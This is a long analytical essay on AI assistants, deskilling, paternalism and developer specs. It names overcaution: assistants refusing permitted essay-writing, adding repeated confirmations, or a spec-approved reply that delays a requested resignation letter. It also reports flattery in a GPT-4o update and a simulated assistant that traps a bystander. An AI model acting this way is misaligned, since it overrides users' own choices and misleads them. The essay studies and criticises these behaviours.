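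Helping one person can also take power away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated assistant that served one user while a bystander pursued his own goals on the same small grid. They counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than he would have with an assistant that acted at random. Each count covered 100 layouts.

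| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost power: assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost power: assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the square the bystander was trying to reach and then stood on that square. In another, it left him trapped in a corner because freeing him didn't help the user.

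Serving the user's inferred goal was no safer for the bystander, and it was far worse when the assistant could freeze him. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing one goal treats other people's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already accounted for the bystander's movements. They also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective. This made him more powerful than before in 52% of the 106 layouts where he had lost power, but the user then reached fewer of her goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be.

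Later work tries to repair the measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that the standard version ignores the limits of human reasoning, whether people reach their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. For example, the standard version assigns 8 bits to the user of a menu with 256 settings, even if she never finds more than four of them. The paper borrows rules for combining individuals' interests from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. It explores the hypothesis that an AI system can be safe and useful without any information about people's goals.

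### Practice with AI and work without it

Empowerment research has mostly measured what people can do with an assistant. Trials in education also test people after the assistant is removed, which gives better evidence of whether their abilities have grown.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, the pupils practised maths, then took an exam without help. One group practised with only their notes and textbook. Another had a chatbot, based on GPT-4, that would answer whatever they asked. For the third, the researchers gave the same model correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

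*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 mostly junior programmers learning an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant while they worked, and everyone then took a quiz without it. In *Learning Not Cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people practised writing cover letters, either alone or with an AI tool that could rewrite the text, and then wrote one unaided.

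| Trial | With AI during practice, compared with no AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted chatbot | Scores 48% higher | Scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Scores 127% higher | No significant difference |
| Shen and Tamkin, coding assistant | About two minutes faster, not significant | 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% |
| Lira and colleagues, writing tool | Less time and effort | Better letters, by 0.40 standard deviations |

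Practice scores were a very poor guide to learning in the maths trial. The guarded tutor more than doubled them, but its pupils did about as well in the exam as those who had only had their notes, so it prevented the harm without producing a measurable benefit. Pupils also misjudged their own learning. Those with the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A developer who trained a model on pupils' ratings would therefore have missed the harm from the unrestricted chatbot.

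The unrestricted chatbot often got the maths wrong, while the guarded one had the solutions, so part of the gap may come from those errors rather than from the unrestricted chatbot's willingness to reveal answers. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give pupils more reliable answers to copy.

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Programmers who handed the whole task over, or relied on the AI to fix their errors, averaged below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more. These groups were small, and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been better programmers to begin with. Access to the assistant was assigned at random, so there is firmer evidence that it reduced learning overall, though the trial measured learning only with a quiz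 taken straight afterwards.

The cover-letter trial shows that people can learn even when they are given help. In a further experiment, people who were shown a letter written by AI, and couldn't edit it, did as well as those who had practised with the tool, probably because the example taught them what a good letter looks like. The student might also learn from a finished essay if she compared it with her own draft before writing another. But cover letters follow a fairly standard pattern, and a finished essay may teach her more about presenting an argument than about working one out.

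### Tutors and study modes

Companies now offer the guarded approach as a product feature. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and offers hints instead of giving the answer right away. Google and Anthropic offer similar settings. Two trials from 2025 tested AI tutors that teach in much the same way.

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class among 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, where they worked on problems in groups. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had written the tutor's instructions carefully and supplied it with step-by-step solutions. They tested students immediately after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much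 students remembered later.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial that Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Pupils who got a maths question wrong chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. On a new topic, pupils who had worked with LearnLM then solved 66% of problems, compared with 61% for those who had worked with a human tutor. The gap is small for a trial of this size, and it was measured with human tutors supervising LearnLM.

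These results are more encouraging than those from Turkey, but the comparisons differ. Kestin and colleagues compared AI with a class, Google and Eedi compared it with human tutors, and Bastani and colleagues compared it with practice alone. Neither the Kestin trial nor the Google and Eedi trial tested a study mode that students can switch off. If students can get a finished essay with one click, the benefit of a study mode depends on how often they keep using it when they are tired. A trial could measure that benefit directly by offering the mode to one group and not another, including everyone in the results whether or not they used it, and testing them unaided at the end of term.

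### When handing over a task costs nothing

Losing a skill doesn't always make a person worse off. *Who's in Charge?* describes a case where technology changes people's behaviour and deskills them, but doesn't count it as reduced empowerment, because the paper focuses mainly on whether people's beliefs and actions remain true to their own values. This seems right for much of what people hand over to technology. If a man forgets how to do long division, but never enjoyed it and always carries a calculator, he has lost little that he cares about.

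A person who hands over a task may still need the skill to check the result. A nurse who uses software to calculate doses should still be able to notice that an answer is ten times too large. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs when an AI writes most of the code. People who hand over a task before they have learned it may therefore be less able to tell when the assistant has done it badly.

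A task may also build an ability that the person does want. The student may not care about essays on the causes of the First World War, but if she hopes to become a lawyer, she will want to be able to construct an argument. She may not know that writing the essays would help her learn this, so she needs information more than persuasion. Some people also value doing the task themselves. An amateur baker could buy better bread than he makes, and an assistant that took over the baking would leave him with only the bread, which is the part he cares about least.

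It also matters whether the person can change her mind later. An adult who lets an app translate menus can still learn Italian at fifty, though it will take some time. A child who never learns to read fluently loses much more, and can't yet judge how much the skill will matter to her. This is a reason to be more careful about letting AI do a child's schoolwork than an adult's paperwork.

Practising one skill also takes time away from others. Suppose a woman has two free hours in the evening and could spend them on her tax return or on the cello. If she does the return herself, she will become slightly better at something she dislikes and does once a year. If an assistant does it correctly, she can practise the cello, and over the year she will probably develop more than she would have by doing everything herself.

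## When helping someone grow becomes paternalism

A woman who asks an AI assistant to do her tax return and spends the evening playing the cello has chosen which of her abilities to develop. If the assistant refused because doing the return herself would be good practice, it would be making that choice for her. A development-centred assistant can be accused of paternalism whenever it acts on a view of someone's growth that the person doesn't share.

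### Means, ends and voluntary choices

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, says that one person treats another paternalistically when three conditions hold:

- They interfere with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- They do so without that person's consent.
- They do so only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare, or promote their interests, values or good.

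The first condition, interference with someone's liberty, is the hardest to apply. Dworkin imagines a father who distrusts one child's handling of money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. He acts for the child's good and without the child's consent, but the child had no claim to the money, so it's doubtful that he has interfered with anyone's liberty. An assistant that won't write a student's essay is in a similar position if the student has no right to its help.

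Seana Shiffrin gave a wider account of paternalism in 2000. She saw its core as putting one's own judgement in place of someone else's about matters that are theirs to decide, which a person can do by withholding help. On her account, refusing to help a friend put up shelves because he relies on other people too much can be paternalistic.

Philosophers also disagree about when paternalism is justified. Soft paternalists allow interference only to make sure that someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear whether he knew about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Similarly, the student might not know that anyone who hands in an AI-written essay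 fails the course. A soft paternalist would let the assistant hold back the essay until it had told her about the rule, but not keep refusing for her own good once she understood.

Another distinction is whether the paternalist corrects a person's means or her ends. Dworkin calls it weak paternalism to correct only mistaken means, such as not wearing a seat belt when you value safety above comfort. Only a strong paternalist would force a helmet on a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in his hair to being safe, because he has made no mistake about means. Coaching the student against her wishes corrects her means if she hopes to become a journalist, but her ends if she doesn't care about writing.

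Appeals to an idealised self make this line harder to draw. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* calls paternalism internal when it holds a person to a standard within her own outlook, including that of her ideal self, as when we coach the student because a wiser version of her would want it. Paternalism is external when the standard comes wholly from outside, as when we coach her because every good life includes writing well. The designer still has to guess what the wiser version would want, even though internal paternalism sounds milder.

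### Five replies to the student

The student asks for a verdict on her draft and for a finished essay. An AI could reply to these requests in at least five ways that might help her grow.

| Reply | Paternalistic? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her honestly that the draft repeats itself | No | No |
| Ask once what she wants from the course, then act on her answer | No | No, unless the wording pushes her towards one answer |
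| Offer to teach her, and write the essay if she declines | No | No |
| Refuse to write the essay, and say that she needs the practice | Yes for Shiffrin, doubtful for Dworkin | No, because it gives the real reason |
| Write a deliberately dull essay so that she gives up and revises her own | Yes | Yes |

Honest criticism may hurt her, but it doesn't interfere with anything she wanted to do. Praising the draft to spare her feelings would be more paternalistic, because Dworkin treats lying as a clear case of interference. One of his examples is a teacher who is less than honest with a student about the student's limited philosophical ability. A developer who makes an assistant flatter people to protect their confidence is being paternalistic. Flattery meant to raise ratings is still deceptive, but it isn't paternalistic, because it isn't for the user's good.

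A question can become an obstacle if the assistant keeps asking it. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) discusses "choice engines", which ask people about their needs and recommend what to choose. He calls a choice engine moderately paternalistic if it puts real barriers in front of some options, such as extra clicks or "are you sure?" messages, and highly paternalistic if it forbids them. By this standard, an assistant can harmlessly ask the student once what she wants, but it becomes moderately paternalistic if it makes her confirm four times that she wants the essay.

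Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. An assistant that won't write a student's essay because handing it in would be unfair to her classmates isn't being paternalistic, but one that refuses for her own good may be. Both might send her the same words, so she can't tell which reason applies unless the assistant explains.

The dull essay is the clearest case of manipulation. Dworkin considers the idea that a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if she would reject it once she knew about it and it would then stop working. By that standard, the dull essay limits her autonomy, since she would ask for a better one as soon as she found out. An assistant might instead list coaching first because people tend to pick the first option. That case is harder to judge because she can see the order but not the reason for it.

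The assistant could tell her the reason. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care decisions in which a default, the option people get if they don't choose, was just as effective when people were told it had been picked because defaults usually work. A well-meaning designer may therefore lose little effectiveness by being open, though that is only one study.

Complaints from users aren't a reliable way to detect manipulation either. In experiments that Dworkin describes, people on both the political left and right supported nudges illustrated with their own side's causes and opposed them when the causes were the other side's. Users might likewise object to being steered towards homework but not towards exercise.

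### The case against steering

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gives two main reasons for leaving adults to run their own lives. AI weakens only the first, that people know their own circumstances far better than any outsider does. *Brave New Nudge*, from the Cosmos Institute, which supports people building AI for human flourishing, concedes that this reason is losing force. Someone's medical records and bank statements may give an AI system facts about her that she has forgotten, but they still may not reveal what matters to her, as the student's two possible futures show.

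Mill's other reason is that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Suppose a woman accepts a choice engine's advice on her car, then her insurance, then her job. Each choice may be better than the one she would have made, but after ten years she may no longer be able to tell when the advice is bad. The better the engine does, the more sense it makes to defer to it and the less practice she gets, which Cosmos Institute calls a ratchet. The institute's evidence is mostly about performance at schoolwork and programming, so it makes the worry plausible but doesn't show that people lose the ability to decide what they want.

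The argument from practice also counts against an assistant that does whatever people ask. A student who never writes an essay gets no practice in constructing an argument. Refusing to write one for her might give her some, but it also takes away practice in deciding how to spend her evening.

Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised the idea of an inner rational agent, makes an argument that doesn't depend on people choosing well. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he judges economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they might want, even if their wants are inconsistent. The cafeteria customer who switches between cake and fruit is well served as long as both are on sale. By the same reasoning, the student should be able to get coaching on Sunday and a finished essay at midnight. Sugden's standard is less useful when people would rather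 not have an option, as with those in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who limited their own screen time.

A further objection is that an AI company's mistakes can affect many schools at once, while a teacher who is too strict about essays affects only her own classes. Suppose 1,000 schools each choose their own policy on AI help with essays, and each policy has a 10% chance of harming pupils. About 100 schools will choose a harmful policy, and they can compare their results with those of the other 900. If one AI company sets a single policy for all of them, with the same 10% chance of harm, the average number of harmed schools doesn't change. But there is now a 10% chance that all 1,000 are harmed, with no unaffected schools to compare them with.

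Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* argues that an AI company can't steer people into living well, even if it is right about what is good for them. The essay follows Aristotle and Mill in treating flourishing as something a person does. If directing one's own life is part of living well, a life in which someone else made all the right choices would lack that part. The essay accepts tools that extend a person's thinking, as a map does, but not those that replace it. It suggests that assistants should make their influence visible, show people the options they didn't take, and make it practical to leave.

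This argument is persuasive against an assistant that makes someone's decisions for her, but less so against one that pushes her to do something herself. A parent can't learn to swim for a child but can insist on lessons, and the child may later choose to swim every day. An adult has more reason to object to such pressure, because she already directs her own life and the pressure overrides some of her choices.

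### The case for steering

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge" in 2008, defend steering people toward choices that make them better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level, changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making them much more expensive.

Their case depends on people making mistakes by their own standards. Sunstein cites an estimate that car buyers value a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents. He also cites studies in which buyers seem to pay close attention to fuel costs, so the size of the mistake is in dispute.

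He thinks AI could also correct a fault in ordinary nudges, which often influence the wrong people. There is evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. As an invented example, suppose 40 of 100 students would each gain 3 units of well-being from practising more and the other 60 would each lose 2. If a coaching default persuades 10 of the first group and 45 of the second, 55 students practise more, but their total well-being falls by 60 units. A personalised system that persuaded 30 from the first group and none from the second would raise it by 90.

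In *Liberal AI* (February 2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome bias and poor information. He also warns that designers may be ill-informed or self-interested and that the systems may be manipulative, and he says the law must guard against these risks. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues similarly want algorithms to be "thought partners" that help each person work out what she would choose after careful thought, because uniform nudges rest on the assumption that the same behaviour is good for everyone.

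Critics ask which of a person's judgements counts. The nurse would reject a year on the compulsive feed beforehand but approve of it afterwards, so the test "as judged by themselves" gives two answers. When Sugden pressed the point, Sunstein replied in 2018 that many cases are easier. A driver who follows a navigation app already wants to reach her destination, and many smokers already wish they could stop. He accepted that some nudges help create the preferences by which people later judge them, and in those cases the test alone can't settle whether the nudge was good. Much development-centred AI is like this, because it is partly meant to help people care about new things.

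Cosmos Institute adds that someone must decide what counts as a bias. The student's wish for a free evening could be a failure of self-control or a reasonable view of how to spend her time. If the system decides which it is, she may mistake its standard for her own better judgement. Personalisation makes this harder to notice, because users get different advice and can't easily compare it.

Defenders of steering can reply that some influence is unavoidable, which is why Sunstein's *Nudging and Choice Architecture* calls it pointless to object to nudging as such. An assistant needs some default for students who express no view, and asking everyone to decide isn't neutral either. Sunstein's *Choosing Not to Choose* notes that many people would rather leave some decisions to a trusted institution, and that forcing them to choose can itself be paternalistic.

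Every design has effects, but it doesn't follow that all influence is equally acceptable. A host has to put the wine somewhere, but that doesn't entitle him to keep refilling a guest's glass when she isn't looking. An assistant can follow the user's last stated choice, disclose its default and make it easy to change.

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) distinguishes libertarian paternalists, who want to preserve freedom of choice, from coercive paternalists, who would go beyond nudges to some bans and mandates. Sunstein is mainly a libertarian paternalist, but he calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which very large harms to people's future selves could outweigh.

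Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) defends the coercive view, arguing that people predictably act against their own goals, so respect for their choices isn't a good enough reason to let them. She would ban cigarettes, since most smokers want long and healthy lives. This is hard paternalism because it overrides even informed choices, though it mostly corrects how people pursue their ends rather than the ends themselves. She would accept a ban only if it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure would be more efficient.

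An assistant's refusal to write essays would probably fail these conditions. A student whom one assistant turns away can open another in seconds, whereas a cigarette ban applies to every shop. Her request also doesn't show whether she wants to write well, so refusing may not serve her goals. Conly's argument works better for severe and common harms, such as the loss of sleep caused by a companion app that keeps users awake until four in the morning.

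In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives a reason to care about ends as well. He argues that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, so a government needn't be neutral between good and worthless ways of living and may, for example, subsidise theatre. But he also thinks that people need an adequate range of worthwhile options, and that coercing them generally violates their autonomy, even when their goals are poor. In the student's case, his view supports making good coaching free and easy to find, but not tricking her into it. A critic would still ask why a company should decide which options are worthwhile.

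### Consent given in advance

Much of this dispute disappears if the person has asked for the interference. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. In his 1972 article *Paternalism*, Dworkin argues that the crew may refuse to untie him. Odysseus may say he has changed his mind, but his earlier order was meant to guard against that change.

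Suppose the student tells the assistant on a Sunday in September to coach her for the rest of term and not to write any essays, whatever she says later. One midnight in November, she asks for an essay. She could be in any of three situations:

- She is tired and wants to go to bed.
- Her grandmother is in hospital, and she has been there all evening.
- She has decided to become an engineer and no longer cares how well she writes.

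Her September instruction covers the first situation well, because she foresaw it and regarded giving in as a lapse. It doesn't clearly cover the second, which she never considered. In the third, she has changed her mind about the goal the rule served, and holding her to the rule would let her earlier self govern her later one. The crew had an easier decision, because the song would soon end and releasing Odysseus would have killed him.

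The assistant sees only a request at midnight, and she could lie about the hospital. One solution is to make cancelling the rule take 24 hours. She will probably still want to cancel it the next day if she has really changed her mind, but not if she was only tired. The delay would do harm if her grandmother were ill and the essay were due at nine, so she might also allow herself two immediate exceptions a term. The September agreement could set the delay, the exceptions and an end date, so that she chooses these too.

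How firmly an assistant should hold her to the agreement depends on how much harm a lapse would do. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel early. That may be reasonable for someone who could lose a house in a night, but a student who gives in once loses only an evening's practice, so an unbreakable rule would be excessive.

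A line in a company's terms of service doesn't give it the kind of permission Odysseus gave his crew to ignore him. He had told them what to do and why, whereas few users know what they accepted when they signed up. Some philosophers justify paternalism when reasonable people would agree to it, as with brief intervention when someone is suicidal. Such hypothetical consent is more useful to a government writing a law for millions of strangers than to an assistant, which can ask the person it is talking to.

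### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to apply these distinctions to a real product. OpenAI withdrew the model's flattering April 2025 update within days, but many people were fond of the model itself. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default and removed it for most users. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it had been the default for 451 days. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as a single model that would adapt to each request, so people no longer had to choose a model.

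Users began protesting within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users objected mainly to losing their choice of model. One compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights. The study measures associations between phrases in posts, so it can't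 establish that the loss of choice had this effect, and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's general approach in a statement that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*. He said OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults", but that this would sometimes include pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted. He said the company would be proud if people made progress towards their own goals and became more satisfied with their lives over the years. This is close to Thaler and Sunstein's test, and it raises the same question of who decides what users really want.

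Wu reports that in September OpenAI began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. If the purpose was to protect those users, this is the episode that best fits Dworkin's definition, because it overrode their choice without their consent and for their own good. A soft paternalist could defend it for someone in an acute crisis, whose choices may not be fully voluntary, but that defence doesn't extend to everyone who brings up an emotional subject.

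On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had previously brought the model back because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It was retiring the model now mainly because newer models had improved in these areas and let users adjust their tone, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI added that this would let it concentrate on the models most people use.

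OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Programmers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into other software.

None of these reasons is that GPT-4o was bad for its users, so on OpenAI's own account the retirement doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition. A company that stops selling a product few people use isn't being paternalistic, even if its customers are upset. Wu notes that OpenAI had elsewhere listed less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. This shows that the company saw a welfare problem with the older model, but not that it retired the model for that reason. If it did, hiding the reason denied users the chance to dispute it.

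The retirement is open to criticism on other grounds. The 0.1% figure is a weak measure of demand if it counts people on free accounts, who couldn't choose GPT-4o after August. It also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to those who did choose it. Users got 15 days' warning, although Altman had promised in August to give "plenty of notice".

People who welcomed the retirement could reply that the protests were a symptom of unhealthy attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model built for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The worry is reasonable, since Kirk and colleagues found that attachment to a warm chatbot can grow while enjoyment of it fades. But if a company interprets every protest this way, users have no way to show that the product was good for them. Some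 people in Lai's sample had lost a tool they used for work.

An openly paternalistic company could have shown users its evidence of harm, offered them a gradual way to leave, and kept the model for adults who had read the evidence and still wanted it. OpenAI would then have had to pay for an old model that few people used. A company that put users' preferences first could also decide that this wasn't worth the money, so we can't infer much from the retirement about which of the two aims OpenAI was following.

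### An informed adult who declines

Suppose a 45-year-old bookkeeper has an AI assistant write all his letters, plan his holidays and choose his books. He knows he is losing the ability to do these things. He spent three months doing them himself at the assistant's suggestion, and he got better at them but was mildly bored. He has thought about what he might become with more effort, and he would rather watch football with his brother. He asks the assistant to stop suggesting that he learn things.

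Most arguments for steering don't apply to him. A soft paternalist has to respect his choice because it is informed and voluntary. Thaler and Sunstein's test gives no reason to nudge him, because by his own judgement he is doing well. Even Conly's main argument doesn't cover him, since he isn't defeating his own goals. Anyone who still wants to override him has to be a strong paternalist and claim that his ends are mistaken.

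A development-centred designer might instead doubt that he has reflected enough. That would be fair if he had decided in five minutes or during a depression. But after a three-month trial, it is hard to say what further reflection would satisfy the designer unless it ended in agreement. Requiring agreement would be an unfair test of whether he has thought carefully, because people can think carefully and still say no.

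Mill's case against selling oneself into slavery gives the designer a better argument. Mill thought a free society shouldn't enforce such a contract, because the person would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. If the bookkeeper let the assistant choose his friends, his job and his vote, he might eventually lose the ability to reconsider the arrangement. Unlike a slave, he would be free to stop at any time, but he could do so only if he still knew how to manage without the assistant.

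That gives the assistant a reason to protect his ability to leave, which is a smaller task than making him grow. It could keep a record of the decisions it makes for him, explain them when he asks, and check once a year whether he still wants the arrangement. The yearly question is a little paternalistic if he has asked the assistant to stop asking questions, but it takes him only a minute to answer.

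A perfectionist may still believe that the man is wasting his abilities, and may be right. If he asked for the assistant's opinion, it could tell him so once. If it kept encouraging him after that, its developer would be claiming to know better than he does what his life is for, even though he has already heard the argument and tried the alternative.

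## Who sets the aim: developers, professional roles, users or law

If a bookkeeper asks his AI assistant to stop urging him to learn things, it will stop only if someone has built it to honour that kind of request. At present, this is mostly up to the company that trains the model. Professional norms, users' own settings and the law could each take part of that decision away from the company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

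Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training its assistant, lists five things for Claude to consider when someone asks for help: what the person wants right now, the goal behind the request, the standards they would take for granted, their right to decide about their own life, and their well-being, including their long-term flourishing. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it unless they have said they want to improve.

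The bookkeeper can keep his arrangement under this test. The student's case is harder. She said in September that she wanted to write well, and that wish clearly counts, but the passage on reliance doesn't settle whether Claude should coach her at midnight, remind her of what she said, or write the essay.

Anthropic hopes to avoid imposing its own idea of the good by drawing on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. Few traditions recommend flattering people or encouraging their isolation, so this approach works well for those questions, but it is less useful for deciding how hard a friend should push, because people disagree about that.

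OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives every rule a level of authority, and these levels show fairly precisely where the company stands between the two aims. Nobody outside OpenAI can switch off a "root" rule. A user can switch off a "user" rule by saying so, unless the app's developer has ruled that out. Even hints from the context can override a "guideline".

OpenAI's rule against relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human company is at the root level, which users can't override. A model that follows it therefore can't be an exclusive partner, even to an adult who has thought it over and wants one. The rule against flattery is at the user level, so a user who wants flattery can ask for it. The default assumption that people's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement is only a guideline. OpenAI says it puts as many rules as possible at the guideline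 level to avoid being paternalistic.

So the *Model Spec* mostly puts users' current preferences first, with a weak default of supporting their development and one firm limit. But its examples sometimes go further than its rules. In one, a user fed up with missing promotions plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. In the approved reply, the assistant recalls that the user is saving for a home, warns that quitting could delay this, and suggests other options before drafting anything. OpenAI marks a reply that just writes the letter as a violation. An assistant could instead write the letter and mention the savings in a note above it, which would give the same warning without making the user ask twice.

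The companies also differ on how much a model should judge for itself. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because it thinks narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about people's needs. Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to check. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if models obeyed or ignored instructions according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be ruling on moral questions very broadly. The company prefers a public chain of command, which people can dispute rule by rule.

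OpenAI is more explicit about development in its approach to teenagers. In December 2025, its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

### Promises about the product

A company can write good rules for a model and still run the product for other ends. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It promised reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and said ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a partner instead of deciding for them. But OpenAI also said it looked at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful.

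Return visits are a form of engagement and share the weaknesses of other engagement measures. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff about severe competitive pressure and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company could pursue that goal by making ChatGPT more useful, so it doesn't contradict the August statement outright, but it did give staff a numerical target for visits. OpenAI has since described its commitment as optimising for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which leaves the company to judge which time is beneficial.

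OpenAI was less consistent about its promise to treat adults as adults. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI moved the launch to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. Adults who wanted the feature had no say in the promise or its withdrawal.

### From the text to the model

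OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't always follow the rules it writes for them. Training can lag behind a new version of the rules, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

The flattering GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model breaking its developer's own rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, reported that early tests showed progress in adherence and room for improvement. The version of the Model Spec released that day already prohibited sycophancy. About ten weeks later, OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update that broke this rule, having approved the launch without a test for sycophancy.

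Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI added emotional reliance to its safety risks in 2025 and trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment, after clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. In OpenAI's automated tests on difficult conversations of this kind, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. This suggests that a company can change such behaviour quickly once it decides to measure it. However, OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, and the results don't show that users became less dependent.

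Broader tests have the same weakness. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of scenarios covering as many of its rules as possible and said the results showed genuine and broad improvement over time. It added that the comparison slightly disadvantages older models because it measures them against newer rules.

Researchers outside the companies have also begun to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) does this by having each model judge its own answers in the main analysis, which makes the test easier to pass, since a model might miss its own mistakes. Even so, the audit found compliance gaps of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers.

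Most of these tests look at short exchanges. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that people who talk to an assistant at length can enter a loop in which it keeps confirming their views and responding to their feelings with apparent empathy. Each reply might pass a test for flattery. Anthropic's text rules out the overall pattern, but a rule about months of conversation is much harder to train on or enforce than a rule about a single reply.

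### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base the aim on neither the company's view of people's good nor the user's current wants. They begin by listing four claims, and they think most alignment work assumes at least one of them, usually two or more.

| Preferentist claim | Main objection | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent | People err systematically, and build their preferences from values and reasons | Model limited human reasoning, and values that people can't always rank |
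| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and so should AI | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't judge which preferences are acceptable | Build tool-like systems that are consistent within a task, or that reason about norms |
| Aligning AI with one person means satisfying their preferences | Preferences change, conflict and depend on context | Follow the norms of the task or role, or of a good assistant |
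| Aligning AI with many people means satisfying their combined preferences | A total may not track welfare or what is acceptable, and people can game it | Find norms that people with different values can agree on |

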